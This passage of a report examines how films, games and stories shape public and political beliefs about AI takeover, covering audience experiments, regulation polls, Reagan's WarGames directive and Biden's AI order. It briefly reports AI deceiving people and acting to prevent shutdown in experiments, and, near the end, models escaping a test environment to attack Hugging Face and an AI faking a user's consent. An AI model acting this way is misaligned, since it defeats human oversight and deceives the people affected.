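This fits the explanation that films only supply words and pictures. But Dorfling relied on viewers' survey answers, and people tend to think their opinions are their own. Appel and colleagues also warn that a film about dangerous technology might have a more negative effect than theirs did.

### Recent experiments and how long effects last

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people a film, novel or game about a robot revolt and then recorded whether they expected one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* comes fairly close, because one of its five groups reads a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks from AI. But the packet contains articles and not fiction, so even a large effect would not show how a film affects beliefs.

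Other recent studies have tested how using AI affects people's beliefs about it, which gives a rough idea of how easily those beliefs change. *First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments* reports an experiment in which some of 220 participants talked briefly to a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. Those who did were less afraid of the chatbot itself, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which more than 1,500 workers got tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on governments' use of AI, while factual information could shift those views considerably.

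If talking to a chatbot or working for an algorithm hardly changes people's general views, watching one film may not either. But a film can show a whole machine uprising, which nobody can experience by chatting or working, so neither study is enough to predict a film's effect.

### Games

Almost nothing is known about games. Riek and colleagues and Sundar and colleagues both asked only about films, and Naneva did not count games separately. Nader and colleagues asked about three game series, but only about how respondents judged the games' portrayal of AI. The table adds the *Terminator* films for comparison.

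| Series | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive portrayal | Negative portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Halo* | 31% | 48% | 25% | 13% |
| *Mass Effect* | 42% | 38% | 29% | 13% |
| *Portal* | 37% | 43% | 31% | 15% |
| *Terminator* films | 35% | 49% | 16% | 35% |

The remaining respondents were unsure or, in the last two columns, called the portrayal mixed. People saw the games as much less negative than *The Terminator*, which is surprising for *Portal* because its main AI character, GLaDOS, spends much of the first game trying to kill the player. Players may like GLaDOS because the character is funny, or some respondents may have rated a game they had never played.

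None of these figures shows whether playing a game changed anyone's beliefs, and results from films may not carry over to games. A film lasts about two hours, but a game can last fifty, and the player makes decisions throughout. In *Mass Effect*, robots built as servants have rebelled against their makers, and the player can eventually make peace between the two sides. A player could conclude that machines will revolt or that such revolts can be settled peacefully, or could draw no conclusion about real machines.

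Gamers also use "AI" for the program that controls their opponents. Someone who regularly beats "the AI" may think AI is rather stupid, and researchers who ask about "AI" in a survey would record this as a belief about the technology. To study games, researchers would need to ask what people play, what happens in those games and which side they play on, because hours of gaming alone would not distinguish a game about a robot war from a football game.

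### How to test the claim with children

The youngest participants in the studies that report ages were 18. Children's beliefs could be easier to change, because children have had less time to form them, and some already judge real robots by the ones in films. Only an experiment could show whether films change what children believe.

Researchers could adapt Appel and colleagues' design by randomly assigning children aged 8 to 10 to watch one of three films. The first would be a family film about a robot uprising, such as *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), in which a phone assistant orders robots to round up the human race. The second would be about a friendly robot, like *Big Hero 6*, and the third would have no robots. Children who had already seen any of the films could not take part, and parents would need to know the plots beforehand.

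The researchers should ask separately whether robots will become smarter than people, whether robots will take over, and how worrying that would be. For the younger children, they could use two monsters who disagree, as the MIT group did. A different adult should ask the questions, ideally on another day and mixed with questions about animals or space. Otherwise a child who is asked about robots right after watching a robot film may guess which answer the adult wants.

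When children are asked matters as much as how the questions are worded. They could answer a few weeks before the film, the day after it, two weeks later and a year later. If those who saw the uprising film were more worried the next day but not two weeks later, the film would have frightened them without changing their beliefs for long. If they mentioned the film more often when explaining their answers but were no more likely to expect a takeover, it would have changed only how they explained their beliefs. If they were still more likely to expect a takeover after a year than children in either of the other groups, that would strongly support the claim that films can change beliefs about AI.

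The study would have to be large. If 30% of children expected a takeover without seeing the uprising film and 40% expected it after seeing it, researchers would need about 360 children in each of three groups, or nearly 1,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With groups as small as those of Appel and colleagues, they would have that chance only if the share rose from 30% to at least about two-thirds. They would need more children if whole school classes watched the same film, because classmates influence each other.

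However, an experiment with one film cannot measure the effect of a childhood of stories. To measure that, researchers could offer free robot films and games to randomly chosen families for a year, then compare all the families who got the offer, including those who didn't use it, with all those who did not get it. Comparing only the keenest viewers would bring back the original problem, since those children probably liked robots already. If the offer barely changed what children watched and played, the study would need even more families to detect an effect on their beliefs.

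Researchers could observe what children do as well as what they say. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments that place people in simulated futures and measure how they behave. In a simulated future classroom, for example, a robot could offer to take over the timetable, and researchers could see whether children who had watched the uprising film were less willing to let it. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge serious doubts about the validity of such simulations. One obvious problem is that a child who refuses may be afraid of the robot or may just be enjoying the game.

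## Beliefs about superhuman AI and support for regulation

Believing that AI will surpass humans could affect what people want governments to do about it, whether or not they get the idea from films. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) looks at this more closely than most polls. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

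### Expecting superhuman AI without wanting it

Respondents first read about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals by itself. They then read about superhuman AI, which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included solving mathematical problems that people have failed to solve for centuries, outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war, and designing better AI systems. No AI system yet does everything on the list.

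| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Nobody should develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Companies should develop it as normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% includes 30% who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and this group is better evidence of firm opposition. The other 34% would accept superhuman AI once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe, so convincing tests might persuade them. Their answer was also easy to choose, because few people would want a company to build something dangerous before checking it.

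At least 31% of respondents both expected superhuman AI and opposed developing it under present conditions (67 + 64 − 100 = 31). Many Britons in the survey by Cave and colleagues felt similarly powerless over AI.

The Future of Life Institute had a stake in these results. In March 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025, shortly after the survey, it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The sponsor's aims are a reason to check how the survey questions were worded, though they don't make the figures wrong.

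The wording was balanced in some ways. Respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated six possible benefits and six risks. But they also read that many AI researchers thought expert-level AI could speed up its own improvement and lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. This resembles the start of many films about robot revolts, in which a machine improves itself and outplans humans, although the description mentions no revolt. The risks respondents then rated included loss of control and human extinction.

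If Bryson Gillette asked its questions in the order in which it reports them, people who had never thought about superhuman AI got a story about it from the survey shortly before giving their opinions. Leaving out the passage about rapid self-improvement for half of the sample would have shown how much the story affected their opinions.

An earlier poll suggests that wording affects support, but not enormously. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. It estimated that 51% of the public supported a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov had just found 58% to 61% support, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral question may explain the lower figure, though it also recruited from a different panel. Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents in both polls.

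Some respondents in the 2025 survey seem to have supported almost any policy. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. At least a third must have supported both, perhaps because they would have accepted either. The answers of people who work in AI are harder to reconcile. 52% of them supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

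### Do people who know more about AI want it less?

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew by asking them whether AI could already do various things, and scored them out of 16. Of the respondents, 24% scored high (at least 12 correct answers) and 15% scored low (seven or fewer).

| Opinion of superhuman AI | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
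| Systems becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to develop it | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Nobody should develop it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

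The 31-point gap over extinction is far too big to be chance. Bryson Gillette concludes that high scorers tend to have "a healthy skepticism of advanced AI", which suggests that knowledge produced the concern, but there are several other explanations.

Low scorers were less likely than high scorers to call most of the reasons good, whether those reasons were for or against developing superhuman AI. The gap averaged 8 percentage points across the six benefits and 25 across the six risks. A general reluctance to agree could therefore explain part of the gap in concern, but probably not most of it.

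The question about risks was also easy to misread. Respondents had to say whether the possible extinction of humanity was a good or a bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. Some may have considered extinction too unlikely to matter. Others may have chosen "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. People who misread this question may also have made careless mistakes on the knowledge test, in which case they would have scored lower and also appeared less concerned than they were.

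Two items on the test were about danger. They gave respondents a point each for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Researchers had seen AI models do both in experiments, so these answers are fair. But someone who just assumes that AI is treacherous would also earn both points, enough to raise a score from 10 to 12 and put that person in the high group. Fewer than half of all respondents got either item right, so the two items may account for much of the difference between high scorers and the rest. Rescoring everyone on the other 14 items would show how much of the link between knowledge and concern remains.

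Age and education may also explain some of the link between scores and concern. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college. Among low scorers, 36% were under 35 and 78% had not been to college. People who opposed superhuman AI were also older than average. Concern could also lead to higher scores, because worried people have more reason to read about AI. High scorers had thought about AI's long-term effects more often than others had.

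Respondents who said they knew a lot gave very different answers from those who scored well. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among those claiming advanced or expert knowledge, and 39% among both daily AI users and low scorers. Some self-declared experts may overestimate what they know. Others may understand AI and approve of it, or have jobs that depend on it.

By contrast, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that people who felt well informed about AI had stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. Of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

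None of this shows that teaching people about AI would make them want more regulation. To test that, researchers could give a random half of a sample a short course on what AI can do, without covering deception or shutdown, and then ask everyone about regulation.

### Polls by others on speed and rules

Large majorities also want slower or more regulated AI development when polls don't describe superhuman AI first. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63% of 5,119 adults said in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said so in a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago.

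These two polls agree even though they handled uncertainty differently. In Pew's survey 16% were not sure, while AP-NORC's published answers leave room for almost no undecided people. AP-NORC found more people who thought the pace was about right or too slow, but hardly any more who thought it too fast. People without a firm view apparently don't just choose the worried answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for its *Artificial Intelligence* report (2026). It found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much.

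| Opinion | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | 74% | 88% | 59% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 67% | 74% | 61% |

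Most Republicans wanted more regulation, though a smaller share than among Democrats. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

These figures don't show which rules people want. A respondent who thinks the government should do more could want a pause on superhuman AI or a label on fake videos. When Quinnipiac asked about political advertisements, 38% wanted to ban AI-generated images and audio, and another 45% wanted to make advertisers disclose them.

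Many people who want regulation also doubt that the government can do it well. Yet *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a national American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some kinds of AI. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures.

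By 2026, after a change of president, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans had fallen from 70% to 61%. Yet Democrats still supported regulation more than Republicans did. The link that Bullock and colleagues found may depend on who is in office, or people may want regulation even if they doubt the current government's ability to regulate AI.

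As early as 2018, 82% of Americans surveyed agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, according to *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report on the survey. Only 6% disagreed, and responses did not differ significantly between statements about AI and statements about robots. However, the statement is mild enough for even an enthusiast to accept, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the total.

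Opinion was much more divided on whether to develop advanced AI at all. GovAI reports that in the same survey 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it and 29% took neither side. In the 2025 survey, 56% opposed expert-level AI, at least until developers could confirm that it was safe. Expert-level AI is the closer match to Zhang and Dafoe's definition. Opposition hasn't necessarily doubled, because the 2018 survey didn't offer the option of safety checks, which many supporters would presumably have wanted too.

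### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that stories about superhuman AI lead people to worry about the wrong things. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debates about risk, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that stories of superintelligence, though important, might draw attention away from pressing issues. One pointed out that such scenarios are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't make them the greatest risk.

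Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 people in the United States in February 2024, the second had 3,000 in Britain and the United States in May, and the third had 4,800 in the United States in June.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big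 their impact would be.

The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

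One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment may therefore have been a fluke, but Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that the evidence for distraction was not consistent, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title.

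Hoes is more cautious in a press release from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The title of a commentary on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further than the evidence. If the two worries were complements, raising one would also raise the other. In the first experiment, reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, but the effect was weaker in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction. The commentary also objects that Hoes, on social media, described the existential threats as "sci-fi doom".

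The experiments test only one version of the distraction claim, that reading about one danger makes people less worried about others. Participants spend a couple of minutes reading five headlines, and the rating scale lets them call every danger serious. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so one subject can displace another even if no reader becomes less worried about the displaced subject. To test for this displacement, researchers would have to track what editors publish, what legislators debate and what funders pay for.

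### Takeover, jobs or something closer to home

Support for regulation could come from fear of a takeover or from more ordinary worries. Rethink Priorities came closest to comparing these by examining which beliefs went together in its 2023 poll. People were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to do more harm than good, worried about it in daily life, or thought it might cause human extinction within 50 years. The poll also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way medicines are regulated. People who expected more good than harm were again more likely to be opposed. Those who worried about AI or thought it might cause extinction tended to be in favor, but these links were not reliable.

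Fear of extinction may therefore matter more for drastic measures than for ordinary regulation. Belief that AI will become more intelligent than people seems to matter less. Women were more doubtful of this than men, yet they were more likely to support a pause. The analysis is correlational, though, and "more harm than good" can cover anything from unemployment to extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

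This evidence shows only how persuasive the messages were relative to each other. A message can come last and still convince people, and three sentences may represent their theme badly. Trippenbach and Scala also work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, and they argue for everyday themes before reporting the test. But they accept that the existential risks are real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

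Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. They also report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that such stories can draw attention to regulation, but it doesn't show what the people searching wanted.

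In a 2024 experiment that Bullock and colleagues cite, Heinrich and Witko found that presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology.

The 2026 polls don't show which fear matters more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders describe the danger of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction". But a respondent who wants "human control" may be thinking of an uprising, or may just want a person to make the final decision about a loan. A Minnesota truck driver they interviewed was most afraid of driverless trucks running on the motorway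 day and night.

People are also much more likely to worry about jobs in general than about their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Generations that worried more about jobs were only slightly more likely to want more regulation. Among Generation Z, 81% expected fewer jobs and 78% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, compared with 66% and 74% of baby boomers. If fear for jobs were the main reason for wanting more regulation, one would expect the generations to differ more in their support for it, though comparing generations can hide a link among individuals.

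Privacy may matter at least as much. In the Annenberg surveys, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, compared with 61% for children's safety online and 58% for employment. In 2018, before ChatGPT, stopping AI-assisted surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties was already among Americans' top priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

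The biggest recent change in the Annenberg surveys was in opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, which rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely moved over the same period. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre for their reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so it can't show whether anyone objected because a superhuman AI might one day run there.

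## Films and stories in government decisions on AI

Unlike most people who worry about AI, a president who finds a film worrying can order a general to look into the danger it shows. Journalists have linked two American presidential orders to films about dangerous computers. The earlier order concerned computer security rather than AI, but its history is much better documented.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

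In *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a third world war. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what happened after the film's release from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks, he put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

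According to Kaplan, the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended 15 months later, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), set up a steering group of senior officials. It also put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of setting security standards for government computers as well as telephone lines.

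New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents this as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. MEL Magazine and the Modern War Institute at West Point tell the same story. All three rely on Kaplan, so they add no independent support.

People in government had worried about computer break-ins long before the film. In April 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation think tank, warned that people with the right skills could get into a shared network and take secret files. The NSA had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications for years. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official whom Vessey asked to answer Reagan's question, knew this and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States. Vessey could reply within a week because his subordinates already knew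 the answer.

Officials were also working from an older policy, which Kaplan's article leaves out. On 7 September 1983 a CIA official wrote a note to accompany an early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film.

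The note, the draft and the published text of the final directive do not mention *WarGames*. The directive gives advances in microelectronics as the reason for a new policy. Officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a presidential directive, so the omission is only weak evidence that the film had no influence. In the note, the CIA official wrote that including "automated information systems", which meant computers, significantly changed the scope of the policy, and that the NSA's new role was controversial. The film could have contributed to that change in scope by helping to get computers into a policy that officials would have revised anyway.

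Officials might have included computers in the directive even without the film. The directive describes telephone and computer systems as merging, which would have made a policy on telephones alone look out of date. Congress was also interested in computer security. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later cited an April 1984 House subcommittee report on the subject, although that report also came after the film.

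The film therefore probably sped up the work and brought the president into it, but it did not create the concern. To show that the film had a larger effect, a historian would need to know what officials had already planned by June 1983 to do with the 1977 directive.

Kaplan writes that Reagan's directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. The published text is milder and tells the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, though censors removed part of the document. Jack Brooks, a Democratic representative from Texas, objected to giving a spy agency such a role at home, and he soon got Congress to pass a law that undid part of the directive. By July 1990 the president had signed a revised version, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

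This policy did not address another danger in *WarGames*, where the military has given control of its missiles to a computer that cannot tell the teenager's game from a real war. Vessey and Latham treated Reagan's question as one about computer break-ins. The episode is good evidence that a film can draw a president's attention to a technical problem, but it doesn't show that films make leaders worry about machines escaping control.

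### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, reported that Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped control and sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. The article appeared on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI.

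Their source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched the film with the president. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and the radio station WFMK called the order "partially inspired" by the film. Reed's remark supports neither version, because it implies that Biden was already worried.

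The rest of the Associated Press article explains why Biden was already worried about AI. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. In June, a month before the film came out, he had met campaigners in San Francisco to talk about AI. The White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which the order built on.

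The order required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government, which is relevant to a machine like the Entity. It also covered privacy, consumer protection, workers and labels for AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien trace the labels to Biden's concern about fake images and sounds, and they don't connect any part of the order to the film. They don't date the screening, so Biden may have seen the film after most of the drafting was done. The film may have made him more uneasy, but there is no evidence that it changed the order or brought it forward.

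Both episodes are well known because an order followed the film. Reporters have little reason to write about a president watching a film and then doing nothing, so these two cases can't show how often films influence policy.

### How stories could mislead officials

The Royal Society argued in 2018 that misleading stories about AI could lead to bad regulation, either because officials believe the stories or because they respond to voters who do. Its report criticised the best-known stories on three grounds.

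One problem with these stories was that their machines usually look human. The Royal Society found this partly understandable, because films need actors and people tend to take humans as the model for anything intelligent. But an official who pictures AI as a humanlike robot may overlook problems that don't involve robots, such as loss of privacy or fragile digital infrastructure. A debate about jobs can also go wrong if everyone imagines a robot replacing one worker and no one considers new kinds of business that make the whole office unnecessary.

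The report also objected to extremes of hope and fear. Excessive hope can end in disappointment, and the report gives nuclear power as an example. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and opponents were still quoting the promise decades later. Excessive fear can stifle useful technology and lead governments to spend years regulating something that never needed it.

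The remaining complaint was that women and people of colour have written few of the most influential AI stories and are seldom the heroes. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a man made of white plastic. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), a man has to judge whether a female robot has humanlike intelligence, and his main qualification is that he will find it attractive. The Royal Society worried that people whose lives AI will affect may take less interest in a debate that seems to be about somebody else, and that officials will then not hear what these people want from the technology.

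The report called controlling what people write "neither achievable nor desirable". It called for scientists to be open about how certain they are, and suggested replacing the humanoid robot with other images, such as ant colonies or the dull everyday uses of AI. It also recommended supporting a wider range of researchers and storytellers, and holding more public discussions, with money for them included in large research programmes. Scientists could also use a famous film to start a conversation and then explain what it gets wrong.

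These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that stories have misled policy. The report summarises discussions at workshops and does not identify an AI law that a film made worse. Kanta Dihal, who worked on the project, told the University of Cambridge that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which she found "slightly terrifying". That reference does not show that the Navy designed a weapon around the laws. The Royal Society itself called for detailed case studies.

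Part of the report's argument is also out of date. It criticised stories for dwelling on things decades or centuries away, and doubted whether human-like AI would ever be possible. AI has since advanced so far that officials can no longer dismiss fears about very capable machines just because such machines don't exist. The Royal Society has archived its project page, *AI narratives*, with a warning that the content may not reflect its current position. The report's criticism about humanoid robots has held up better, since the most capable AI systems are programs running in data centres.

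The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, says more varied portrayals were necessary "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". This aim is in some tension with good policy, which may require less public confidence if the technology turns out to be dangerous.

### When a film reaches officials before the experts do

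Defenders of these stories can reply that fiction sometimes draws officials' attention to a danger when experts have failed to. *WarGames* is their best example. Ware published his warning 16 years before the film, but Kaplan writes that the screening brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time.

Ware had helped with the script, so in a sense the film conveyed an expert's warning. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, went to see him because they doubted that anyone could really telephone a NORAD computer. Ware, who had helped design its software, told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a connection open.

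The Royal Society accepted a version of this reply. Some participants in its workshops thought fear of nuclear disaster had helped make people in the industry take safety seriously, and the Society acknowledged in its report that extreme fear can get researchers and regulators to consider safety early.

The reply is harder to support for loss of control over AI. Writers described the danger before officials did, as *R.U.R.* shows, but officials also have to act on the story. Biden had months of briefings before the order, and Reagan's officials were concerned with human intruders. A more modest claim is that films make a warning easier to grasp, because officials can already picture a machine that won't obey. That would fit the studies of audiences, in which a film could leave viewers with a clearer picture of robots without much changing what they wanted. Films can also leave officials with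 a picture of the wrong danger.

### Marching robots and a letter to the prime minister

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a secure testing environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the attack when he called for slower AI development. He feared that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for more caution. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that the warnings that revived the debate came from inside the AI industry.

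Donald Trump responded two days later with six social media posts. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had warned about software spreading through computer networks, but Trump replaced this with a scene from a film, which is much easier to ridicule.

In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump also claimed that restrictions would please only China, and asked why business leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them. Falling behind China is a serious concern, and it is reasonable to question a company's motives, but AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet whatever China does and whatever Amodei wants. Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.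 When he returned to office in 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Newspapers and commentators use the same imagery. Euronews titled an interview about the warnings from Altman and Amodei *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026). In the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), the columnist Steven Greenhut discusses a report of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. In one, an AI inserted fake messages into a conversation to make the user appear to have consented to something. Greenhut compares the report to the moment in *The Terminator* just before Skynet becomes self-aware.

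Despite the headline, Greenhut doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous. He opposes regulation because, he argues, legislatures can barely manage the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles and so have no hope of controlling systems that even their makers don't understand. That argument deserves an answer, but it doesn't depend on films about robots. It also gives no reason to "chill", since a danger is worse if governments can't control it.

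In Britain, Andy Burnham reached the opposite conclusion from Trump. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he called for common global standards for advanced AI at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), he called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wanted people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check their work, and AI to serve the public good.

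Burnham made the announcement to a committee of MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript of the exchange. In it, Burnham bases his warning on conversations with AI companies and on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had written that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

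A machine that improves itself until nobody can control it is also a familiar film plot, so Burnham's critics could call his warning science fiction as easily as Trump called Amodei's a hoax. A better criticism would be that Burnham sounded more certain than the letter. The institute described itself as "highly uncertain" about where this would lead. Burnham read that out to the MPs, but in his written statement he said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

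### What calling a warning "science fiction" shows

The members of Congress who hid their smiles in 1983 presumably thought Reagan was confusing a film with real life. They were wrong about the break-in, but they could not have learned this from the film alone. Vessey learned it by asking people who knew about the computers.

Evidence for a claim is something we would be more likely to see if the claim were true than if it were false. Screenwriters choose plots that will hold an audience, so there would be films about machines taking over whether or not machines could ever do it. *The Terminator* is therefore no reason to think a takeover more or less likely. *WarGames* is only a partial exception. Someone who knew that Ware had advised the writers would have had good reason to take the film's break-in seriously, but only because Ware knew about NORAD's computer, and his knowledge would have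 been equally good evidence without the film.

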